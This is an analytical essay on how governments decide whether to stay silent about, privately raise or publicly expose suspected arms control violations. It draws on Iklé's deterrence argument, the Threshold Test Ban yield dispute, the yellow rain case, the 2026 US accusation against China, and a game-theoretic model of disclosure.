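# Publicize, raise privately or keep quiet: how a state responds to a suspected treaty violation

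## The decision a state faces once it suspects a breach

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Each party checks on the others with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors (known as national technical means), with agents and, where the agreement allows, with inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data relevant to an obligation, from verification, which is a political judgment on whether a party is keeping to it. A government that judges another party to be in breach then has to decide what to do about it and whom to tell.

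### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the problem its standard form. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state that is tempted to cheat unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He put the case to a wider audience in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, and the article's title, *After Detection—What?*, became the usual name for the problem. The debate at the time was about banning nuclear tests, and it was mostly about how to detect a hidden explosion.

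Simple arithmetic shows why he thought this emphasis was misplaced. Let G be what the violator gains if the breach goes unpunished, and L what it loses, compared with a state that complied, if the injured state punishes it. Let p be the probability of detection and r the probability that a response follows detection. Cheating stops being worthwhile, on average, once p × r × L is larger than (1 − p × r) × G. Suppose p is 90 percent. If a response to detection is certain, any penalty above one ninth of the gain deters cheating. If a response follows only one detection in five, the penalty must exceed about four and a half times the gain, and perfect detection would reduce that only to four times the gain.

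Iklé sorted the possible consequences into four kinds. The first was the reaction of world opinion, from which he expected little because the public's memory is short. The second was the political reaction of the injured country, including economic sanctions. He thought such measures would matter more to cautious violators than to adventurous ones, and he doubted that governments would sustain them, since the injured state often values its long-term policies more than redress for one evasion.

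The other two kinds are military. "Restorative" measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. In the arithmetic above, they set L at zero, so no probability of detection short of certainty deters, because a violator gains if it escapes detection and loses nothing if caught. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." Punitive measures go further, with the injured state giving up negotiated restraint and rearming until the violator is worse off than before. Iklé held that only this prospect deters well, but he also saw that the state carrying it out must spend more on defense and accept a greater risk of military competition.

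The interwar years support his view. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, traces Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty from 1919 to 1935. When the Allies discovered some of the violations in the 1920s, Germany complied only as far as it had to. It complied more when Britain and France acted together, but by 1927 both had tired of enforcement. When Hitler openly disavowed the limits in 1935, the Allies only protested. The study also covers Iraq, North Korea and a Soviet radar, and finds that only the radar dispute ended in a peaceful return to compliance. As Koch and colleagues concede, every case involves noncompliance, so the study cannot show how often fear of a response deterred states from cheating.

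One remedy is to decide on the response before a breach is suspected. Koch and colleagues urge the United States to identify likely violations and its responses to them before it signs a treaty. An article in War on the Rocks on limits for artificial intelligence assumes that the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how they would respond to one. A promise to respond raises r only if the suspected state believes it.

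### What had changed by 2001

Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held. Some of the changes he lists favor the enforcer. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures since 1961, many with a commission, review conference or inspectorate that could take up a complaint. Sanctions had become more precise, and the worst offenders were now isolated states instead of a rival superpower.

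Other changes made the problem harder. A nuclear test either happens or does not, but the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research and forbids offensive research, and the two are hard to tell apart. Most agreements now had many parties, and a breach seldom threatened all of them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Even restoring the balance was sometimes not an option. The United States was not going to respond to a Russian germ-weapons program by rebuilding the biological arsenal it had voluntarily given up in 1969.

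Roberts concluded that the problem had hardly changed, although its context had changed fundamentally. He found few examples of restored compliance that did not depend on a change of regime. His evidence included Iraq, which he treated as a state whose illicit weapons posed a real and substantial threat. But Koch and colleagues report that the American-led coalition that invaded in 2003 discovered that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of its prohibited weapons, most of the undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had breached its obligations by obstructing inspectors and filing false declarations, but it did not have the arsenal that other governments inferred from this. Iklé's question starts from a detected violation, which a government about to respond cannot always take for granted.

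### Who knows what

All these disputes involve three roles. The detecting state has found signs of a breach through its intelligence and must decide what to do with them. The suspected state is the one it believes broke the agreement. A third state is any other state whose own compliance may depend on what it learns about the breach, such as a neighbor that gave up a weapons program on the understanding that others would do the same.

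The detecting state often knows things that third states do not, because few governments can afford the satellites, listening posts and networks of agents that find hidden programs, and secrecy keeps the findings from spreading. *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes checking on treaties as closely tied to sensitive military intelligence, and the technology as so complex that most people could not judge its limits even with full information. A third state that hears an accusation is therefore usually asked to trust the accuser. The suspected state knows what it has done but not how much the other side has seen.

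This advantage has shrunk somewhat. Roberts noted in 2001 that the internet already let private individuals investigate treaty compliance, and commercial satellite images now let outsiders see much that only two governments once could. A state that detects a large construction site and plans to keep quiet about it must consider that someone else may publicize it.

### The ladder of options

Iklé was concerned mainly with penalties. A government also has to decide how widely to share what it knows. Its options can be roughly ordered from telling nobody to publicly breaking with the treaty.

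| Step | Who learns of the finding | What the detecting state can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Nobody outside its own government | Everything except the time lost |
| Warn the suspected state alone | The suspected state | The complaint, but not the warning that someone is watching |
| Tell selected allies | The chosen governments | Its policy, but not the information |
| Give evidence in confidence to an international body | The body's staff, and its members if it reports to them | Further cooperation, but perhaps not an inquiry that has begun |
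| Leak with authorization | Everyone, unofficially | Official backing, which it can withhold; the story remains |
| Accuse openly without evidence | Everyone | The charge, at a cost to its credibility |
| Accuse with evidence | Everyone, with clues to how it knows | The charge, but not the exposure of the source |
| Suspend or leave the treaty | Everyone | A suspension; after leaving, it needs the other parties to agree to a return |

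A state that suspects a breach has three main options. Under quiet tolerance, it withholds the finding from other states and the public and imposes no penalty. Raising the matter privately means complaining confidentially to the suspected state through a treaty commission, an envoy or a leader's letter. These two options can overlap, because a government that warns the suspected state in private and then lets the matter drop is still practicing quiet tolerance. Going public means making an official, open accusation, with or without evidence. An authorized leak falls just short of going public because the government can decline to confirm it.

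As the last column shows, commitments are easier to undo than disclosures. A government can drop a complaint, lift a sanction or end a suspension, but it cannot make another government forget. This makes some of the lower steps less reversible than they look. A private warning commits the government to nothing in public and leaves every harsher step available, but it also reveals to the suspected state that its concealment has failed, and a specific warning may reveal where. Suspending a treaty is a much more serious legal step, but it can be easier to reverse. Silence keeps fewer options open than it seems to, because the suspected program advances in the meantime. If the story comes out later, the government also has to explain both the breach and its own silence.

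A state can share its evidence with an international body in confidence, hoping to prompt action without exposing its sources and methods, meaning the agents, sensors and techniques behind the finding. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal what they know about violations but hold back for fear of this exposure. Their answer is an organization equipped to receive secret evidence, analyze it and act on it without publishing it. They apply the argument to nuclear agencies in a later book chapter, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020). Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judges such sharing critical to effective verification, but points out that the intelligence agency may lose a source and the international body may come to look like the instrument of whichever government supplies the intelligence.

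The ladder measures how widely a state discloses a suspected breach, and penalties are a separate matter. Koch and colleagues list the responses open to an injured state: inaction, accommodation, a revised agreement, diplomatic pressure, a retaliatory breach of some other limit, economic sanctions, and military improvements, threats or action. A government can do some of these without explanation, such as hardening its missile silos. The punitive measures Iklé relied on cannot stay secret for long, at least in a democracy, because legislators have to approve the money and allies have to join the sanctions, and both will ask for reasons. World opinion cannot react to a breach that has not been made public. A state that commits itself to secrecy has thus already given up most of the consequences that were supposed to deter the breach.

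### Aims that conflict

Choosing a response is hard because a state that suspects a breach usually has five aims: to end the violation, save the agreement, protect its intelligence source, hold its alliance together, and satisfy its own voters and legislators.

A state that responds to a suspected breach can lose the agreement without stopping the violation, as the United States did with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the North was to receive energy and economic benefits in return for keeping its nuclear obligations. In 2002 the United States learned of a secret uranium enrichment program. Koch and colleagues recount that the Framework collapsed that autumn, North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Silence might not have done better, since the enrichment was under way while the agreement was still in force. Open accusation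 does not reliably stop a violator either. In May 2015 American officials publicly accused Syria of using chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 Syria used the nerve agent sarin.

Analysts disagree about whether publicity helps or harms the agreement itself. The usual view is that exposure strengthens rules, but Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that it often weakens them, because it raises the known rate of cheating and makes other states feel more threatened. On their account, governments that understand this publicize violations selectively. Roberts, by contrast, worried more about an arms control regime that has decayed without visible signs than about one that has failed openly, because the major powers will do little to repair it while other states hedge in secret. The disagreement is largely about whether third states would find out anyway. Silence may keep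 them compliant if they would not, but otherwise it only delays their reaction and adds a grievance.

Protecting the source conflicts with nearly every other aim, because the evidence that would convince an ally or a skeptical senator is often the evidence that would show the suspected state what to hide next time. But SIPRI judged in the 1980s that the United States had been much too secretive, which left the public with leaks and guesswork and damaged confidence in verification as a whole.

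Allies are hard to persuade, only partly because of the evidence. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons, the so-called Yellow Rain, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince others, and according to Roberts, this led many friendly governments to conclude that they could not trust American evidence. He adds that some of them must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to sanctions.

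The fullest account of why elected leaders avoid declaring a breach comes from Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator. President Reagan's aide William Clark sent him Wallop's article in October 1983, and it is now in *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a folder of staff papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. Building on Iklé, Wallop argued that politicians doubt their evidence will persuade the public, and that many have staked their reputations on the treaty. Whoever declares a violation must also propose a new policy to make up for it, which will be more expensive and more frightening than the old one. Negotiations are always in progress, so there is never a good time to declare one. Each ally also treats the others' hesitation as a reason for its own. Wallop's example was the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who later admitted that fear of losing an election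 had kept him from acknowledging Germany's violations of Versailles.

Wallop opposed the SALT II treaty on strategic arms, and he describes only the pressures toward silence. *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, a later Wall Street Journal opinion article by a participant in the Reagan administration's internal debates, likewise describes leaders who ignore a violation, then call the evidence inconclusive, then belittle the offense. Domestic politics can also push toward accusation. Roberts observed that groups hostile to arms control seized on every allegation as proof that arms control was foolish, which led its supporters to suspect bad faith in accusations that deserved a hearing. Presidents may accuse too early if they fear the opponents, or wait too long if they depend on the supporters.

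Three cases illustrate the main options. Through the 1980s the United States watched Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, advance toward a nuclear weapon, and for most of that time it kept much of what it knew to itself. In 1983 it detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one, and it repeatedly accused Moscow in public until Moscow conceded the violation in 1989. It first complained privately to Russia about the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in 2013, then accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

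## Judging whether the evidence shows a violation

A finding that another state has broken an agreement answers three separate questions: what happened, whether the text forbids it, and whether the state did it deliberately. Certainty about one does not carry over to the others. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk plainly existed, for example, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed radars of that type anywhere if they served to track objects in space, so the finding depended on what the radar was for. Reagan, in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, a document of 1987, set out each case under the headings "obligation," "issue" and "finding." This at least lets a reader see whether a dispute is about the facts or about the text. (Whether a violation is also a material breach, which officials debated that year, is a further legal question.)

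The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain that the treaty allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. A test that seemed to measure 170 kilotons might therefore have been a legal test that the instruments misread, an accidental breach that the treaty allowed, or a deliberate violation.

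### Degrees of certainty

American compliance reports grade their findings. President Reagan used the whole scale in one paragraph of a message to Congress on 1 February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). He wrote that the Soviet Union had "violated" the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar, had "probably violated" a ban on deploying the SS-16 missile, and was "likely to have violated" the 150-kiloton limit. He called the evidence on mobile missile-defense components "ambiguous" and found the Soviet Union in compliance on the reuse of dismantled missile sites.

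The message does not define these grades, and it is unclear whether "likely" is weaker than "probably." Both presumably mean a chance above one half, which could be anything from a near guess to near certainty. The grades also don't show whether an obligation was legally binding. Reagan applied "violated" both to binding treaties and to the Helsinki Final Act, which was a political commitment.

Findings also tend to lose their hedges as they are passed on. A year earlier, in the message published by the Reagan Library (1984), the administration had announced "violations and probable violations" on seven issues. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, the underlying report called the evidence inconclusive on three of the seven, and outside experts doubted all seven. Later reports made a simpler distinction. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms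 Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) separates violations from "concerns" about possible ones. Its findings also draw on intelligence that foreign governments cannot check because it appears only in the classified version.

### From a sign to a probability

An invented example shows what a grade like "probable" ought to reflect. Suppose that before any new intelligence arrives, the detecting state puts the chance that another party is secretly testing a banned weapon at 10 percent. A satellite then photographs unusual digging at a test site. Analysts believe that such digging would appear in 80 percent of real breaches and in 5 percent of innocent cases. Of 1,000 situations like this one, 100 would be breaches and 900 would be innocent. The digging would appear in 80 of the breaches and 45 of the innocent cases, so the chance of a breach is now 80 out of 125, or 64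 percent. As a formula:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

Suppose the state then intercepts an order for specialized instruments, which it would expect in 60 percent of breaches and 10 percent of innocent cases. The order would appear in 48 of the 80 breaches with digging and 4.5 of the 45 innocent cases, so the chance of a breach rises to about 91 percent.

This second step works only if the two signs are independent. If the "order" came from an informant who had heard about the digging and guessed the rest, it would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 64 percent. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An outsider who began at 1 percent and accepted every other number would end at 49 percent, so two honest governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a breach is likely. Analysts can most easily misjudge how often the digging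 appears in innocent cases. If the true rate is 20 percent, the first sign raises the chance of a breach only to 31 percent.

How sure a government must be before it accuses depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from a true charge and L the loss from a false one, both compared with saying nothing. Accusing is worthwhile on average when the chance of a breach exceeds L / (L + G). If a false charge loses 3 and a true one gains 2, the threshold is 60 percent. The digging alone would then barely justify an accusation, and a small change in the starting estimate would reverse the answer. Asking confidentially does less damage if the suspicion is wrong. If the loss were 0.5 and the gain still 2, the threshold would be 20 percent. The formula leaves out waiting for better evidence, which may be better than either accusing or staying silent if the suspected program is moving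 slowly.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The accusations depended on how analysts estimated yield from seismic readings.

A distant seismic station does not measure yield directly. It records P waves, the compressional waves that travel through the body of the earth, and seismologists compute a magnitude (mb) from their amplitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Van der Vink and Paine give its general form as

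M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from past tests. The official values of A and B were secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a version for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 mb − 4.95

The hot upper mantle under Nevada weakens P waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, weakens them much less, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger magnitude there. An analyst who wants to use the Nevada formula must first subtract this difference, called the bias. Because the scale is logarithmic, each 0.1 of magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. The largest Soviet tests in the years after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, and the Nevada formula gives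 these yields for it:

| Bias subtracted | Where the value comes from | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No correction | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government from 1977 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | One method, based on the wave spectrum | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | about 173 kilotons |
| 0.50 | The value that would put the test exactly at the limit | 150 kilotons |

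The Nevada formula had already overestimated a test in 1965, when it put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. When the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests nevertheless started reporting yields well over the limit. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the claim. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data indicated, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made the unit less likely to miss a real violation, but it also made legal tests near the limit look like violations.

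Officials then misread the random error that remained. They described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or lower, and the same chance of measuring 600 or higher, so a cheater could not count on the error. If a state complies but tests right at the limit, about half of all unbiased measurements will be above it, so a high reading is very weak evidence of cheating. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that a violation was likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which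 treated a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues the opposite, that the Carter administration introduced the bias correction to avoid confronting Moscow and thereby turned apparent 300-kiloton tests into legal ones. It treats the repeated high readings from one area of Kazakhstan as especially suspicious. But an error in the bias correction shifts every reading from a site in the same direction, so repeated high readings there are not independent evidence of violations. Evernden and Marsh also compared the P waves with surface waves, which the heat under Nevada hardly affects. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did.

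This evidence doesn't prove that every Soviet test was legal. Even with a bias of 0.45, the five largest explosions at Semipalatinsk average about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh accept that these tests may have slightly exceeded the limit, though a larger bias or different rock could also explain the result. Van der Vink and Paine, who wanted a complete test ban, found all Soviet tests within the scatter expected from yields of 150 kilotons or less. The data are compatible with compliance or a small excess, but they don't support the Defense Department's warnings to Congress of 300- to 450-kiloton tests.

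The United States could have sought better data by ratifying the treaty, which provided for each side to hand over the yields of two tests from each testing area once both had ratified it. But Washington would not seek ratification, and the exchange took place only in June 1988. That year, Soviet scientists watched an American test in Nevada at which the on-site method the Reagan administration preferred measured 155 to 163 kilotons. American officials declared the test within the limit by allowing for measurement error, which they had not done when they accused Moscow. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold. The same problem arises with any limit that outsiders can check only indirectly, such as one on the size of an AI training run.

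### Yellow rain

In the yellow rain case, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in Berlin on 13 September 1981 that physical evidence from Southeast Asia contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies in Laos and Cambodia and of using them in Afghanistan. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention clearly forbade such acts, so the difficulty was establishing whether they had happened.

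Tucker (2001) reconstructs the case in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*. Hmong refugees from Laos, where the CIA had once recruited Hmong fighters, described aircraft releasing an oily yellow liquid that caused vomiting, bleeding and death. Defectors spoke of Soviet chemical shells. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist in Minnesota, found three toxins in leaves and stems from Cambodia. In February 1982 the US intelligence agencies conceded that the evidence of a Soviet role was not scientific proof, but called the case "thoroughly convincing" because so many pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion.

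Many of the strands of evidence had the same origin. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former Hmong army officers. The officers chose whom the Americans would interview, and the interviewers asked leading questions. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin examined the records of 217 interviews and found only five people who described all the symptoms in Haig's report. American officials interviewed some of the same refugees again between 1983 and 1985 and could confirm little or nothing.

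The laboratory evidence also weakened. In January 1982 a British government scientist discovered that the yellow material was mostly pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues showed that it closely matched the droppings of Asian honeybees, including the hollow, digested pollen grains. In 1984 they watched swarms in Thailand release yellow showers over an acre or more. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 environmental samples and found no toxins. British scientists found none in about 70 samples, including portions of some that Mirocha had reported as positive. Mirocha had also analyzed more than 250 control samples, but only a small fraction of the results became public, so outsiders could not tell how often his method would find toxins where no attack had occurred.

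Defenders of the charge answered that the toxins decay within days and that the government laboratories had tested old samples. They also asked why bees would defecate only on villages that communist armies were attacking. Meselson replied that reports came from wherever American officials went to collect them. The bee explanation fits the yellow spots well but the deaths less well. Meselson attributed the deaths to moldy food, and Tucker leaves open the possibility that the attackers used some other chemical. When Tucker wrote, Washington had still not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia, although Robert Gates, at his 1991 hearing to become CIA director, called the Afghan part "false."

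Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, told Tucker that the evidence may not have been enough to "convict" but justified expressing concern publicly, because waiting for proof would have put lives at risk. His threshold reflected the large gain he saw in a true charge. Tucker agrees that the standard should vary. He would accept a preponderance of evidence for voicing concern or requesting an inspection, but would want something close to the criminal standard before urging other states to impose sanctions. Haig, however, had gone beyond voicing concern by announcing a discovery before other laboratories had repeated the result, and the doubts about American evidence that followed were part of the harm.

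### A suspected Chinese test

The US accusation against China in February 2026 relies on a much weaker signal. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. According to GMA News, he dated one "yield-producing test" to 22 June 2020 and said that China had hidden its activities by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground chamber. Decoupling can reduce the seismic signal nearly a hundredfold, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that Washington had previously spoken only of concerns about Chinese testing, and The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* adds that the US compliance report of April 2025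 had not mentioned such a test.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The station belongs to the network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The same day, CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below that level, and the data alone could not establish their cause. The published coordinates are roughly 60 kilometers apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although locations for such weak events are imprecise.

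China's ambassador in Geneva did not answer the charge directly at the meeting, but on 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that he cited an earlier CTBTO statement that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. That statement did not rule out a test, because a small or well-decoupled explosion could escape identification. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three remaining possibilities: a test too weak for the network to detect, a test that the data center missed, or no test at all.

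Other evidence did not help outsiders decide whether China had conducted a test. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* cites an analysis of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that could neither support nor disprove the charge. By 17 February no other government had confirmed it, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). The test-ban treaty provides further ways to settle such disputes, but only once it enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States. A decoupled test would produce a faint tremor, but so would a small earthquake. To change an outsider's estimate by much, Washington would need evidence that is common in tests and rare in earthquakes, such as a distinctive pattern of waves or intelligence from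 inside the test program.

### Error or intent

Even when the facts and the treaty text are both clear, the detecting state has to judge whether the breach was a mistake or deliberate, and scholars disagree about which to assume. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording or from a government's inability to do what it promised. If so, the first response should be to ask for an explanation, agree on what the text means and offer help. Penalties burden the states that impose them and do not give a weak government the capacity it lacks.

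In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered that states' good record of compliance mostly reflects undemanding treaties. States comply easily with agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. When an agreement requires them to give up more, they gain more by cheating, and it takes a larger penalty to stop them. If this argument is right, even the first complaint under a demanding treaty should come with a credible threat to penalize the violator if it continues.

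The Threshold Test Ban Treaty fits their argument. American officials had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons before settling on 150, and van der Vink and Paine think the higher figure won because it hardly affected the US weapons program. Both sides also had almost two years to test larger warheads before the limit took effect. Compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence of how either side would have behaved under one that stopped a program it wanted. The 10 percent starting estimate in the invented example would therefore be too low for a demanding treaty if the government had based it on undemanding ones.

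The provision a state is suspected of violating gives some indication of whether the violation was deliberate. The U.S. Department of State pointed out in 2005 that a state can break the inspection rules in Article III of the NPT by mistake, whereas trying to build a weapon, which Article II forbids, is necessarily deliberate. In the same report, the department praised Albania for declaring chemical weapons it had newly discovered and found that North Korea had violated both articles. The patient requests for clarification that Chayes and Chayes favor are sensible in a case like Albania's, but in a case like North Korea's they mainly give the program more time.

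A government that cannot tell whether another state is violating a treaty can ask for something that a compliant state could supply with little harm to itself, such as the yields of a few past tests, and treat a refusal as further evidence of a violation. This evidence is weak, because compliant states also have military secrets to protect.

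## Predicting how other states will react

Before disclosing a suspected violation, a government that is satisfied with its evidence still has to predict whether exposure would make the suspected state stop and how third states would react. Disclosure can help on both counts, because other governments can join in penalties and states that comply can expect to hear about cheating. Carnegie and Carson accept this for many cases. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (International Organization, 2018), they use a game-theoretic model to work out when disclosure fails to help, and they compare the results with American decisions about 13 secret nuclear programs.

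### How disclosure can spread a breach

A third state that learns of a breach may respond by breaking the agreement too, which is called a reactive violation. Disclosure can cause one in two ways.

News of a violation may reveal a threat to other states. A government that learns its neighbor is building a bomb has a stronger reason to want one than when it was unsure. This applies mainly to the violator's rivals and neighbors, and only to agreements under which one state's cheating leaves others worse off, such as arms control, ceasefires and trade rules. Most human rights violations do not endanger other countries.

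The news may also show that breaches are more common than other states had thought. Carnegie and Carson call this effect pessimism. They take the idea from sociologists such as Erving Goffman and Robert Merton, who argued that a rule can survive partly because people don't know how often others break it. Someone who believes that nearly everyone pays their taxes expects to be disgraced for cheating, but expects less disgrace after discovering that many people cheat. Pessimism can therefore affect even distant states that the violator doesn't threaten. It should be strongest when a rule is new and few states have committed to it, and weak when everyone already assumes that cheating is common.

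In *The Blessings of Secrecy*, an article about intelligence agencies, Rovner (2020) briefly makes the same argument and adds that silence can give policymakers time to find a safer response.

### The game, move by move

The game has three players: the suspected state, the third state and the detecting state, which Carnegie and Carson call the enforcer.

1. Chance determines how much the suspected state would gain from a breach. The gain is small with probability p and large with probability 1 − p.
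2. The suspected state complies or breaches. The detecting state sees which, and also knows how large the gain is. The third state sees neither.
3. After a breach, chance determines how much the detecting state can do about it. It can impose a heavy punishment with probability q and only a light one with probability 1 − q.
4. The detecting state reveals the breach or hides it.
5. If it reveals the breach, the suspected state either returns to compliance and escapes punishment, or continues and suffers it. A state whose breach stays hidden suffers nothing.
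6. The third state complies or breaches. After a disclosure it knows what the suspected state has done. After silence it cannot tell whether the suspected state complied or the detecting state is hiding something.

This analysis assumes that the detecting state cannot invent a breach and that its evidence is never wrong. These assumptions remove the doubts that made the yellow rain allegations so hard to judge, leaving only the question of what to do with a true finding.

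The third state's choice depends on what it gains from other states' compliance, from breaching the treaty itself, and from being able to defend itself. Suppose it gains 5 for each state that complies, including itself, and 3 from its own breach. If both states breach, it gains another 4 from self-defense.

| | Third state complies | Third state breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected state complied | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
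| Suspected state breached | 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The third state does best by doing whatever the suspected state did. If it puts the chance of a hidden breach at k, complying is worth 10 − 5k on average and breaching is worth 8 − k. It therefore complies if k is below 50 percent.

These numbers satisfy the condition in Carnegie and Carson's appendix for information to matter. Complying must be worth more to the third state than the gain from a breach alone, but less than that gain plus the value of self-defense (here, 5 lies between 3 and 7). Outside this range, the third state would do the same thing whatever it heard, so the detecting state would have no reason to hide a breach.

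### What a third state infers from silence

The third state knows that the detecting state sometimes hides breaches, so silence does not convince it that nothing happened. Suppose that states with little to gain comply, because they would back down even under a light punishment. States with a lot to gain breach, and back down only under a heavy one. The detecting state reveals a breach if it can punish heavily and hides it if it can't. The third state then hears nothing in two situations: when the suspected state complied, which has probability p, and when a breach stayed hidden, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Carnegie and Carson accordingly give its belief in a hidden breach as

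k = (1 − p)(1 − q) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

When p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, suspicion is low. Out of 100 cases, the suspected state complies in 60, breaches and backs down after exposure in 20, and breaches without exposure in the other 20. The third state hears nothing in 80 cases, and a breach is hidden in 20 of those. It therefore estimates a 25 percent chance of a breach and complies, so hiding the breach works.

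Suspicion is high when p = 0.3 and q = 0.2. Out of 100 cases, the suspected state complies in 30, backs down in 14 and breaches without exposure in 56. The third state hears nothing in 86 cases, 56 of which conceal a breach, so it puts the chance of a breach at 65 percent and breaches the treaty itself, even in the 30 cases where the suspected state complied.

The figures are higher if even a heavy punishment would not change a determined state's behavior, because the detecting state would then want to hide every breach. The chance of a hidden breach after silence would be 1 − p, or 40 percent under low suspicion and 70 percent under high suspicion.

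We can use similar numbers to work out what the detecting state should do. Suppose it gains 5 from each state that complies and loses 1 if it hides a breach, because hiding it takes effort and the story might come out.

| If it reveals the breach | If it hides the breach | Value of revealing | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected state backs down and the third state complies | The third state complies | 10 | 4 |
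| The suspected state continues, but the third state complies | The third state complies | 5 | 4 |
| The suspected state continues and the third state breaches | The third state complies | 0 | 4 |
| The suspected state continues and the third state breaches | The third state breaches | 0 | −1 |

Hiding is the better choice only in the third row. The article's main result is that a detecting state should hide a breach only if exposure would not reverse it and would set off a reactive violation that silence would prevent.

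The appendix shows that even under low suspicion, the game also has a stable outcome in which the third state treats silence as a sign of guilt and breaches, and the detecting state reveals every breach. An innocent state could then prove itself only by breaching in full view and backing down. Carnegie and Carson leave this outcome out of their tests because a real government could invite inspectors instead. But the payoffs alone do not determine how a third state interprets silence. Silence is safer when the third state already has some trust in the suspected state.

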